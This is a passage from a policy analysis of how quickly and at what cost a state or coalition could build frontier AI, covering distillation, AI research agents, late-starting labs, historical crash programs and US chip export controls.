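Distillation lets a follower learn from a model whose weights it cannot download. The follower sends many questions to the stronger model, collects the answers, discards the wrong ones and trains its own model on the rest. Answers that include the intermediate reasoning steps are the most useful.

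When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it tested how much a smaller model could gain from R1's worked solutions. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba in two separate ways. The model solved 47% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition after extensive reinforcement learning, and 73% after training on examples from R1 without reinforcement learning. The small model could learn from solutions it would rarely have found on its own, and training on them took much less compute.

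By imitating the leader's stronger model, a follower can reproduce in weeks an ability that took the leader months to develop. But the follower can copy only abilities that the model has and that the follower thinks to ask about. Someone still has to discover the next improvement, and imitation gives the follower little practice at doing so.

Distillation also requires access to the leaders' models. Developers can hide a model's reasoning, limit the number of questions, close suspicious accounts or keep the model to themselves. If the leaders use each new model internally for six months before selling it, a follower that distills it on the day of release is learning from a six-month-old system, and the follower's own training adds to the lag. If the leaders stop selling to the follower's country, it can learn only from answers collected earlier and from open-weight models.

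States may also try to steal weights or methods, which could save a great deal of time.

### AI agents as research staff

AI agents now do much of the work in a frontier laboratory, so a crash program needs access to good agents as well as good people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents used by the company's researchers completed without human help 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

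Part of that improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out. The increase in use is clearer. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day.

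OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this means 1,800 people with such agents would be worth about as much as 3,000 without them. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, and people who use a tool all day may overrate it, but they also know better than outsiders how much it helps them.

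People still make the most important decisions. In a September report with the same title, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers interviewed for the November report still criticized the agents' research judgment. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

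Google DeepMind is more cautious. The safety report for its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says that humans remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work. Decrypt reported in October that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the safety report, unless much changed in a few weeks or the report uses "significant" in a different sense.

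Under the 46-week plan, agents could do a great deal of work but save little time. If they halve the time spent preparing and interpreting experiments, each round takes 2.25 weeks instead of three. The eight rounds then take 18 weeks instead of 24, and the whole plan takes 40 weeks instead of 46. The chips still need just as long to run the experiments and train the model. OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

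But agents can also increase the number and quality of experiments in each round, which would improve the resulting model without shortening the plan. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). On those figures, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR ran no controlled experiment, and its estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. In that case, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.3 times the earlier rate.

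Even the lower figure, a factor of 1.3, could greatly delay a follower. A state that is 12 months behind and would advance 1.5 times as fast as the leaders if both had equally good agents would catch up in 24 months. If only the leaders have useful agents and gain a factor of 1.3 from them, the state's relative speed falls to about 1.15 and catching up takes well over six years. If they gain a factor of 1.7, its relative speed falls below 1 and it never catches up.

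Few followers would be that badly off, because they could at least run an open-weight agent. But in an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht says that American researchers who moved to a European laboratory without Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code would be "a lot slower". He suggests negotiating an exception for coding agents at the start, perhaps by offering to run them on the program's own chips, and then replacing them with the program's own model as soon as possible.

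He sets aside $3 billion for foreign agents in the first 18 months. OpenAI's figures imply a similar amount, since about 3,150 people each using $2,400 worth per working day would use $2.8 billion worth in that time. But use at OpenAI roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October, so a budget based on October's level may not last the 18 months.

There is a good case that agents help latecomers more than leaders. As long as companies sell them, a new laboratory can rent in an afternoon much of the engineering labor that its rivals spent years recruiting. Agents also seem best at the routine skills a new team is short of. In OpenAI's November figures, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. In 2026 these teams reported fewer visitors, and one ended its office hours. A new laboratory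 has no such experts, so an agent that can do their job is worth more to it than to an established laboratory.

Both views can be right, depending on whether the state can still buy access to AI agents. If it can, the agents probably narrow the gap in ordinary engineering but not in judgment. If suppliers cut it off, it loses them just as its crash program begins. A state that expects to need such a program should therefore practice working with open-weight agents beforehand, even if they are worse than the ones it can buy.

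### Companies that started late

Five companies show how long catching up has taken. None was a government program, and all could buy or rent at least some advanced chips. In the table, "best position" means the release that brought the company closest to the public frontier, or close to the top of its field.

| Company | Start | Best position | Months | Lag then | Lag in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
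| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 28 | about 0 | unclear, but no longer among the leaders |
| Meta's rebuilt laboratory | June 2025 | Muse Wonder, October 2026 | 15 | 3 months or more | 5 months or more |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 18 | about 4 months | more than 3 months |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 43 | about 3 months | about 3 months |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 10 | more than 11 months | more than 3 months |

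xAI came closest to what a crash program would look like. It began with about a dozen people, many from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and within 18 months had Colossus running. Grok 4 was level with the best public models when it appeared. By June 2026, however, the company was renting out its compute to Anthropic, which Leicht takes as a sign that there is little business in being second-best. A state could copy the first 28 months and still lose its place in the following year.

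Meta had even more money and many chips. It reorganized its AI work in mid-2025 after disappointing results and offered researchers some of the highest pay in the industry. Its lag can only be estimated roughly. Its model Muse Wonder, released on October 12, 2026, scored 44 in November on Artificial Analysis' index of AI performance. Google's best large model scored 53 on the same index in September, up from 30 a little over seven months earlier, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). If Google improved at a steady pace, it passed 44 in early July, three months before Muse Wonder's release. Meta was further behind the leaders, because Google had only just rejoined the top three. A larger version, Muse Wonder Full, may have a shorter lag.

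Meta had almost every advantage, including a working laboratory, and still needed 15 months to get within several months of the frontier. A state starting from nothing would probably need longer.

DeepSeek reported using only 2,048 Nvidia chips for the final training run of the model underlying R1, though that count excludes its experiments and earlier models. R1 was comparable to a reasoning model that OpenAI had first shown about four months earlier. The 18 months slightly understates how long it would take to start from nothing, because DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already had thousands of AI chips and people who knew how to use them. *A Blueprint* cites DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that clever design and focus can replace some spending, but notes that both stayed below the frontier.

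Moonshot took much longer but has held its position better. It raised about $1 billion from Alibaba and others in early 2024 and now makes the best open-weight model. The other open-weight developers are further behind, which is why DeepSeek and Mistral have lags of more than three months in the table.

Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and the company raised almost €500 million in its first eight months. Ten months after its founding, it had a model somewhat weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 11 months earlier. Good people were enough to produce a respectable model quickly, but Mistral has not come close to the frontier since, and it never had compute on the scale of xAI or Meta.

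These five are also the companies people remember. Inflection AI, an American company founded in 2022, raised about $1.5 billion before Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. Germany's Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models the same year. Other companies have presumably trained models too poor to release and told nobody. An analyst who averages only the survivors will therefore underestimate how long catching up takes and how often it fails. A state might keep paying for a failing program after private investors would have stopped, so its failure could take longer to show.

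### How long the team and its models take

A core team could be ready for large experiments in three to nine months if the state can recruit abroad. xAI announced its founding team four months after the company was set up, and Meta hired many of its new researchers within a single summer. A state would also need time to arrange visas and find people willing to work for a government. If it has only its own engineers, it would more realistically need six to twelve months, because they would first have to learn by training smaller models.

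The time after that depends on how many generations of models the team needs. One generation takes about 11 months on the plan above, two take 21 and three take 32. xAI and DeepSeek both released several weaker models before their best one, so assuming a single generation is optimistic. The ranges below cover success on the first or second generation for recruits from frontier laboratories, and on the second or third for a domestic team.

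| Step | Months with experienced recruits | Months with domestic staff only |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble a core team | 3 to 9 | 6 to 12 |
| Then adapt an open-weight model | about 5 | 5 to 8 |
| Or train a model near the frontier | 11 to 21 | 21 to 32 |

The last two rows assume that chips and sites are ready when the team is. With experienced recruits, assembling the team and training a model near the frontier take 14 to 30 months, a range that includes the 15 to 28 months that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI needed. With domestic staff only, the range is 27 to 44 months. Moonshot took 43 months, but DeepSeek was much faster, so the range is probably too pessimistic for a country with very strong graduates and plenty of chips.

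In most states the team will be ready before the power supply is, so it can make some of its mistakes on rented chips during construction.

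## Paying for the program and running it

Leicht estimates that a program to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. More than half would pay for chips and data centers, and about an eighth for staff. The largest other item is $80 billion to maintain public support through cheaper electricity, payments to regions that host data centers, and compensation for people the program hurts. He calls this a package of bribes. He expects public support to fade before the first frontier model appears, so a government would be unwise to cut this spending entirely, even though it buys no computing.

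The state would have to keep paying after the first four years, until its own models earned money. Leicht expects a new frontier model to be useful for about three months before newer models overtake it. American companies pay for their next model partly out of revenue, which a new laboratory would not have. However, the state would own the laboratory and could later sell part of it.

### Which states could pay alone

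The table compares three budgets with the yearly output of four states. The first budget is Leicht's. The second covers a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, which would cost about $65 billion at Leicht's prices. Spending this over two years and adding $7 billion a year for staff on lower pay brings the total to about $40 billion a year. The third covers enough chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's and the experiments around it, and costs about $19 billion in one year, including staff. The two smaller budgets leave out rented compute and payments to the public.

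| State | Output, 2025 (rounded) | Leicht's program, $125 billion a year | OpenAI-sized fleet, $40 billion a year | Grok 4-sized run, $19 billion once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $5.1 trillion | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Japan | $4.3 trillion | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Saudi Arabia | $1.3 trillion | 9.6% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| United Arab Emirates | $0.57 trillion | 22% | 7% | 3.3% |

Berg and Ho estimate that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year, and the Apollo program 0.8%. Germany or Japan could pay for the middle option with about the same share of its output as the United States spent on Apollo. Leicht's program would take three to four times that share, and it would have to last four years.

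Both countries have raised money on this scale before. In March 2025 Germany changed its constitution to allow a €500 billion special fund for infrastructure. Leicht compares this fund to his AI program's budget, which is similar in total at about €430 billion. But the AI program would need €107 billion a year, while Germany plans to spend its fund over twelve years, at about €42 billion a year. Japan's parliament passed an emergency budget of ¥25.7 trillion in April 2020, almost 5% of the country's annual output, within weeks of the cabinet's first draft.

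The Emirates' ability to pay depends more on savings than on economic output. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds hold well over $1 trillion, so the government could pay for Leicht's program by selling part of its portfolio, although that would be a huge bet on one project. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has about $900 billion, but most of it is in Saudi companies and building projects that would be hard to sell quickly.

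Much of the money would go abroad to buy chips, whereas the United States spent most of the Manhattan Project's budget on American workers and firms. The need for foreign currency would not stop the Emirates, which hold plenty of dollars, or Japan, which has more than $1 trillion in foreign reserves. But the domestic economy would get less back than it would from building a road or a shipyard.

Leicht nevertheless writes that "no single country could" do it. He argues that private capital markets outside the United States are too shallow, so governments would have to carry the cost, and no government could carry it alone. He also argues that a single state could not resist American pressure. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* similarly concludes that no such state could afford to sustain a frontier program by itself without a wartime economy.

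On cost alone, they are probably too pessimistic about Germany and Japan. A crash program assumes wartime urgency, and 2.5 to 3% of output is far below what the United States spent on the Second World War, which was more than a third of its output at the peak. The *Blueprint* also projects much lower costs than Leicht does, with $6.6 billion for the leading training run in 2028 and $20.6 billion for the leading computing cluster. Germany could pay for one of each with about half a percent of a year's output. Experiments and further runs would add to that, but the total would have to be several times higher to be unaffordable.

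Germany and Japan could therefore each pay for even the largest program without partners if their voters accepted the cost for four years. The Emirates could pay for it from savings. Saudi Arabia could afford the two smaller programs, but Leicht's would take up most of what its government can spend on anything new.

### A state agency or a national company

A state agency can keep secrets and use emergency powers directly. But public pay scales and purchasing rules would prevent it from hiring people away from frontier laboratories or signing a large chip contract within days, so parliament would have to exempt it from both. The Manhattan Project avoided much of this problem by using contractors. The US Army controlled the money and set priorities, companies such as DuPont built and ran the plants, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory.

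A national company can hire and buy more freely. Japan already has a candidate in Noetra, a company chosen by the state's technology development agency. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), 44 companies and organizations have invested in it, and it plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Noetra develops models for robots and industry, so it is not a frontier program, but the government could enlarge it. Its many owners might be a handicap in a crisis because they would have to agree on what to drop.

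South Korea lets several consortia compete for public support. Brookings reports that four Korean models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models, although they do not match the best American and Chinese ones. A contest shows the government which team is strongest, but it also divides the chips among the teams. A state short of chips should probably hold a brief contest and then give all its support to the winner.

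Leicht proposes a mix of government agency and private company. Founders chosen for their research judgment would run the laboratory as they would a private firm. Each participating government would appoint a senior "project czar", whose staff would tell ministries what the laboratory needs and explain to the laboratory what limits the ministries face. The czars and their staff would have no say in technical work. A single state could use the same arrangement with one czar.

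### Sharing the program with other states

The economic case for a joint venture is that states can share the cost of training a model and then each run their own copies. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares this to sharing the cost of writing a book and printing it separately. Leicht thinks the most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. His program would cost them 0.5% of their combined output of about $25 trillion each year, close to the share of US output spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

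The partners have to agree first, and the leaders keep advancing while they negotiate. If a state starts L months behind, makes no progress for D months and then advances r times as fast as the leaders, it catches up after:

**D + (L + D)/(r − 1) months**

Suppose a state is 12 months behind. Alone, it would advance 1.25 times as fast as the leaders and catch up in 48 months. With partners, it would have more chips and better people, advance 1.5 times as fast, and catch up in 24 months if work began at once. But each month of negotiation before work begins would add three months to that total, so after eight months of talks the state would catch up no sooner than it would have alone.

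European governments have needed more than eight months to raise money jointly, even in an emergency. The European Commission proposed a common recovery fund in May 2020, early in the pandemic, and national leaders agreed on it in July. Every member state then had to ratify the borrowing, and the EU raised the first money in June 2021, almost 13 months after the proposal. Brookings proposes a European bond for AI but expects similar obstacles, because the EU's long-term budget requires unanimity and opponents could challenge new common borrowing in court.

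Germany was faster on its own. In 2025 it changed its constitution less than three weeks after party leaders announced the plan, though parliament did not pass the law setting up the fund until September. It is therefore reasonable to allow one to six months for the decision on a national program and nine to 18 months for a joint one. A coalition of three or four governments could decide faster than the whole EU.

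Partners can also leave. Leicht expects Washington to offer individual members large data center investments or exemptions from export controls if they drop out. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably. To keep the others from leaving, he would make members irrevocably commit most of their money, people and sites at the start.

Leicht and the *Blueprint* both cite Airbus as a model, but Britain, which signed the first agreement with France and West Germany in 1967, withdrew in 1969. The project survived, partly because the British company that designed the wings stayed in at its own risk. The first aircraft flew in 1972, five years after the agreement, which would be too slow for AI.

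A state in a hurry could start alone and let others buy in later on published terms. It would lose no time to negotiation, and its partners would be joining an existing program. But it would have to bear the early costs and any foreign retaliation by itself.

### The EU's gigafactories

The EU's planned AI "gigafactories" are the best current evidence of how quickly European states build AI computing together in ordinary conditions. These are very large data centers, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The program has moved slowly:

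- February 2025: the European Commission announces a plan to raise €20 billion for gigafactories.
- Early 2026: the EU adopts the regulation that allows public support for them.
- July 30, 2026: the Commission invites bids for up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money.
- October 2026: it moves the deadline from November 12 to December 3, having received no bids, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported.
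- November 2026: it moves the deadline again, to December 30, for the part of the tender in which a Spanish consortium is competing.

El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the European Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and start construction that year. When the tender opened, the aim was to have the sites operating by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). That would be about 40 months after the first announcement. If all seven gigafactories used Blackwell-class chips, they would have about 1.75 million H100-equivalents in total, roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

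Most of the delay comes before construction starts. The EU and its member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running instead of paying to build it, so investors have to finance the site first and find other customers for most of its capacity. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU's share of these purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match the EU's contribution. The EU has committed only €1 billion so far, and a further €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. National rivalry adds to the difficulty. Brookings describes member states competing over where the computing will go and whose companies will lead, and Haeck's *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (2026) names five countries that back plans for the largest sites.

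A crash program could avoid much of this by paying for the sites directly. The gigafactories are therefore a better guide to how much Europe will have ready when an emergency begins than to how fast it could build during one. They may also be less useful in a crisis than their size suggests. Open Future notes that the tender allows foreign cloud companies to be major customers and can exempt the services they sell from the EU's sovereignty conditions. A government that took over a site with such customers would have to break their contracts before it could use all the chips.

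Other European dates have slipped too. In November 2025 the *Blueprint* expected five gigafactories by 2027 and a French supercomputer, Alice Recoque, in 2026. The supercomputer is now due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Analysts counting a European state's chips should leave out planned machines until they are running.

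### Earlier state programs

Governments have tried to catch up in strategic technologies many times. Of the five programs below, two were on a wartime scale and three were smaller computing programs.

| Program | Start and end | Cost | Result | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (United States) | 1942 to 1945 | about $2 billion at the time | a bomb in three years | top priority, several methods tried at once |
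| Soviet bomb | August 1945 to August 1949 | no reliable figure; hundreds of thousands of workers | a bomb in four years | known design, vast labor force |
| Plan Calcul (France) | 1966 to 1975 | several hundred million francs in the first five years | merger with an American-controlled rival | small market, divided owners |
| Chip consortium (Japan) | 1976 to 1980 | about ¥70 billion, some 40% of it public | a leading position in memory chips | clear goal, experienced firms |
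| Fifth Generation computers (Japan) | 1982 to 1992 | about ¥54 billion | working machines that few people wanted | ten-year bet on one approach |

Only the two bomb programs were crash programs in size. The Japanese chip consortium cost less than 0.01% of national output a year.

When the Manhattan Project began, nobody knew which method of producing fissile material would work, so the United States built large plants for several of them at once and gave the project priority for scarce materials. In the summer of 1944, its scientists found that their first design for a plutonium bomb would fail. They reorganized the laboratory around another design and tested it a year later. An AI program could also spend money to protect itself against mistakes, by preparing two or three model designs in parallel. It would need more chips, but it would not lose a whole generation of models if one design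 failed. The leaders also have such failures, or at least delays. Berg and Ho note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and effort to train than the company expected.

The Soviet Union started with much better information. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed it a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and a US government report published in August 1945 revealed which production methods had worked. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Yet the program took about a year longer than the American one, because the country had little uranium and had to build the reactors and plants from scratch. It started its first reactor in December 1946, partly with uranium taken from Germany. A state that has a copied AI model but few chips is in a similar position.

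France's Plan Calcul is the closest precedent for a program that begins with a cut-off from foreign technology. In the mid-1960s the US government refused to let France's nuclear weapons laboratory buy an American supercomputer, and General Electric took control of Bull, France's leading computer maker. The French government responded by merging smaller firms into a national champion, CII, which at first sold American designs under license and relied heavily on public orders. In 1973 CII joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a joint venture, Unidata, to compete with IBM. Two years later a new French government merged CII with the American-controlled Honeywell-Bull, and Unidata collapsed. By then the original emergency had passed, since France had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968 without a supercomputer of its own.

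Japan's two programs had similar budgets and opposite results. The chip consortium brought together five large companies that already made chips and feared that IBM was about to introduce much denser ones. They shared research on manufacturing methods they all needed, but competed on products. The Fifth Generation project tried to overtake the United States with computers designed for logical reasoning. It produced working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that there was little reason to buy the specialized ones.

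Leicht wants to copy the one method known to produce frontier models and considers the alternatives unlikely to succeed. The *Blueprint* instead recommends betting on promising research that does not depend on matching the leaders' scale. For a program with a deadline, the Japanese experience favors Leicht's approach, though two cases are too few to settle the question. A state that cannot get enough chips may have to try the alternatives anyway.

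### Political interference

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, argues that bad management has stopped more nuclear weapons programs than lack of means. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) compares programs that began before 1970 with those that began after. All seven of the earlier programs succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones had succeeded by 2012, and those took about 17 years. Knowledge and equipment had spread, so the later programs should have been faster if technical difficulty were the main obstacle. Hymans returns to this puzzle in *The threat of nuclear proliferation*.

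His explanation in *Achieving nuclear ambitions* (Hymans, 2012) is that more of the later programs took place in states whose rulers govern through personal loyalty. In a state with a professional civil service, politicians set the goal and mostly leave technical decisions to scientists. Where a ruler's favorites can overrule anyone, they set impossible deadlines and change methods on a whim. Scientists then hide bad news or stop caring about the work.

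Iraq is his main example. In a review of the book for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Mark Hibbs describes how Hussein Kamel, a relative of Saddam Hussein, took over the program in 1987, when, by Hymans's account, it was slowly starting to make progress. Kamel dropped the enrichment method the scientists had been developing and switched to gas centrifuges. He bought parts on the black market, which exposed the work to foreign scrutiny, and intimidated the scientists with unrealistic deadlines. Kamel also launched the crash program of August 1990.

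There are good reasons to doubt that interference explains most of the difference. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, so the later programs also faced export controls, inspections and sometimes air strikes. Several of the early programs belonged to great powers with strong industry, and most of the later ones did not. Seventeen programs are too few to separate these causes reliably.

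Some brutal governments also succeeded. Stalin put the head of his secret police in charge of the Soviet bomb, and it worked on the first test. Hymans may have underrated North Korea as well. He told The Diplomat (2012) that Washington had consistently overestimated the country's progress, and he dismissed the result as a "measly nuclear capability". Five years later North Korea tested a device that probably yielded more than 100 kilotons, several times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

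But the mechanism is plausible for AI, because a laboratory depends heavily on its researchers' judgment about which experiments to run. If a minister forces a change of design halfway through, the program probably loses one generation of models, which is about ten months under the plan in the previous section. A crash program makes such orders more tempting, since the leaders who pay for it want early results.

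Hymans's theory predicts that Germany and Japan would manage their scientists fairly well, because both have professional civil services. They are more likely to fail by creating too many committees, which his theory does not cover. The theory predicts more interference in the Gulf monarchies, where a few members of the ruling families can overrule any manager. Yet the Emirates hired a South Korean company to build four nuclear reactors and have run them successfully with foreign help, so their rulers can leave experts alone when they choose to. But research requires more freedom than building a power station to a proven design. An analyst could learn more from whether the technical heads of a government's existing AI laboratories keep their jobs after bad news, and from how often officials change the laboratories' goals.

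## Obstruction by other states, and the warning they get

Other states can stop a crash program even if the government running it manages its laboratory well. The chips have to be imported, and making them requires suppliers in at least five places, several of which could hold up deliveries on their own.

| State | What it could withhold | When chip deliveries would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia's chips, chip design software, many of the machines in chip plants | at once for finished chips |
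| Taiwan | fabrication by TSMC, much of the packaging | within weeks |
| South Korea | high-bandwidth memory | within weeks to months |
| Japan | silicon wafers, light-sensitive coatings and the machines that apply them | when chipmakers' stocks run out, probably within months |
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines and their maintenance | after a year or so for new machines, much sooner for maintenance |

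The times in the last column are rough estimates. Only the top row describes a direct threat to a state that buys finished chips. The other rows matter mainly because the states listed in them could threaten the United States in return.

American control also extends to chips made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can require a license for an AI chip made in another country if the maker used American technology, and every advanced plant does. The rule still applies worldwide after the latest changes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Washington blocked sales to a country, TSMC could not supply it without breaking American law, even if Taiwan's government approved the sale.

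### American rules in late 2026

Germany and Japan can currently buy Nvidia's chips without an American license. The Biden administration introduced a worldwide license requirement in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, formally abolished it on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Buyers in China still need licenses, as do buyers in several other groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The rule extends the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies operating in those five countries.

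The Secretary of Commerce can add any other country after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The stated reason for adding the five was the risk of diversion, in which someone passes the chips on to a forbidden user. Germany poses little such risk, but the US government would make that judgment, and it might want to stop Germany's program. The June cut-off of AI models came without warning, so a state can't count on much notice.

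A listed state would also find it harder to have its own chip designs made by TSMC. Chip manufacturers must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip, and the November rule gives designers in listed countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

Renting compute abroad may not work either. The rule requires a license to send chips to any data center that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. German and Japanese customers face no such limit, but the United States could impose a similar one on them.

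Among the Gulf states, the United Arab Emirates has the best terms for importing AI chips. Since July 10, 2026, its government and a list of approved companies have been able to import them without a license. The list includes the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 and eight American ones, among them Microsoft and OpenAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Saudi Arabia did not get the same status, but a November 2025 license allowed its state-backed AI company, Humain, up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That is roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of the smaller fleet considered in this estimate.

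According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Emirati exemption covers government agencies and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. A company that is not on the list needs a license even to receive chips from another firm inside the country, so a crash program could import chips freely through a ministry but not through a new national company. The two Emirati firms must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again for approval. If they become American, many of the chips in the Emirates will belong to firms that have to obey American orders.

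These rules could change again soon. On February 26, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a draft rule on AI exports to the White House for review, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes license tiers based on planned computing capacity, the lowest of which covers up to 1,000 GB300 chips. A crash program would need at least a hundred times as many. An analyst should therefore check the rules on the day of the estimate and consider how they would change if the US government opposed the program.

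### The coercion shield

Leicht expects Washington to try to stop chip sales to a program that aimed to match American AI. He points out that a ban would be easy because the legal powers exist, nearly all the chips come through one American firm, and American customers would buy the chips that the program could not.

Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". The coalition behind the program would threaten to respond to any cutoff of chips by withholding lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian states joined, memory. Leicht thinks this is more promising than the threats Europeans usually make about ASML, because the whole coalition would back it and it would target Nvidia as well as the US government. Nvidia cannot stay in business without those inputs, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for the program. The demand is also modest, since the United States would only have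 to keep selling chips.

The plan depends on five premises:

1. The coalition controls inputs that American chip companies cannot replace.
2. Its members would really stop exporting them, at the expense of their own firms.
3. The United States would feel the shortage before the program ran out of time.
4. American retaliation in other areas would cost the coalition less than the program is worth.
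5. Washington would see continued chip sales as the easier course, because it does not expect the program to succeed.

The coalition's control is strongest over lithography, because of ASML. But Japan and South Korea, which Leicht does not count on as members, supply most of the memory and the specialized materials that chip plants use up continuously. Without them, the coalition would mainly control machines that plants buy years ahead.

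ASML also depends on other countries. It makes important parts of its light sources in San Diego, where the US government could stop their export. Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier* reports that a German coatings company that supplies ASML faced a shutdown because it lacked Chinese rare earths. Washington and Beijing could therefore each interrupt production of the machines the coalition wants to use as a threat.

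European governments have shown more interest in protecting ASML's sales than in restricting them. The United States has been pressing for tighter limits on what the company sells to China. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would extend the limits on ASML's most advanced machines to an older type it can still sell there. In June, the Dutch trade minister lobbied against the bill in Washington (24matins, *L’Europe conteste le nouveau tour de vis américain sur les puces*, 2026). Reiners warned in November that the pressure could return (*New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, 2026), and at the end of that month the EU cautioned the United States against coercive measures (dpa-AFX, *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster*, 2026).

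This dispute shows that the EU is prepared to resist Washington in public to protect the sales of ASML, a Dutch company. But the shield would require ASML to stop supplying its largest customers, the plants that make chips for American firms. ASML will depend on those customers even more if the United States succeeds in closing the Chinese market.

### Who could hold out longer

A halt in new lithography machines would take a long time to cause harm, because chip plants would keep using the machines they have. Output would stop growing, but it wouldn't fall. Suppose that output would otherwise have risen by half in the second year after the halt, and that all of this growth needed new machines. American companies would then receive a third fewer chips than they had expected, while the program would receive none.

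The program might still be able to wait for a while, because chips are often not what holds it up:

**chip delay it can absorb = months until sites have power − months until chips would have arrived**

On the estimates above, a fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents might need 24 months for powered sites and 12 months for chips. An embargo that began early and lasted less than 12 months would not delay the program, provided it kept its place in Nvidia's queue. If the embargo began after the sites were ready, each month of it would delay the program by about a month.

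The coalition could do damage much faster by ending maintenance. ASML's engineers service its machines in the chip plants, and without them and the company's spare parts, output would probably fall within months. But stopping maintenance would hurt TSMC and Samsung first, and with them Taiwan, South Korea and every industry that needs advanced chips. It would also reduce the supply of chips the program wants to buy. The threat may be frightening, but the coalition could not carry it out for long without hurting itself.

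Leicht has some basis for hoping that Nvidia would take the program's side. He thinks the company's wish for many buyers is the main unofficial reason Washington has hesitated to restrict chip sales to China. Chips are also harder to present as dangerous than a model that can find software flaws. But Nvidia can currently sell everything it makes, so it would probably fight harder over its own supplies than over the program's order.

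The best evidence that such a threat can work comes from China. In April 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth magnets, and some foreign car plants had to pause production within weeks. The United States responded by stopping sales of chip design software to China, among other things, and lifted that ban in early July as part of a deal. China's customers used the magnets every day and had few in stock. China also had no American troops defending it that the United States could withdraw.

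### Trade, defense and a threat already used

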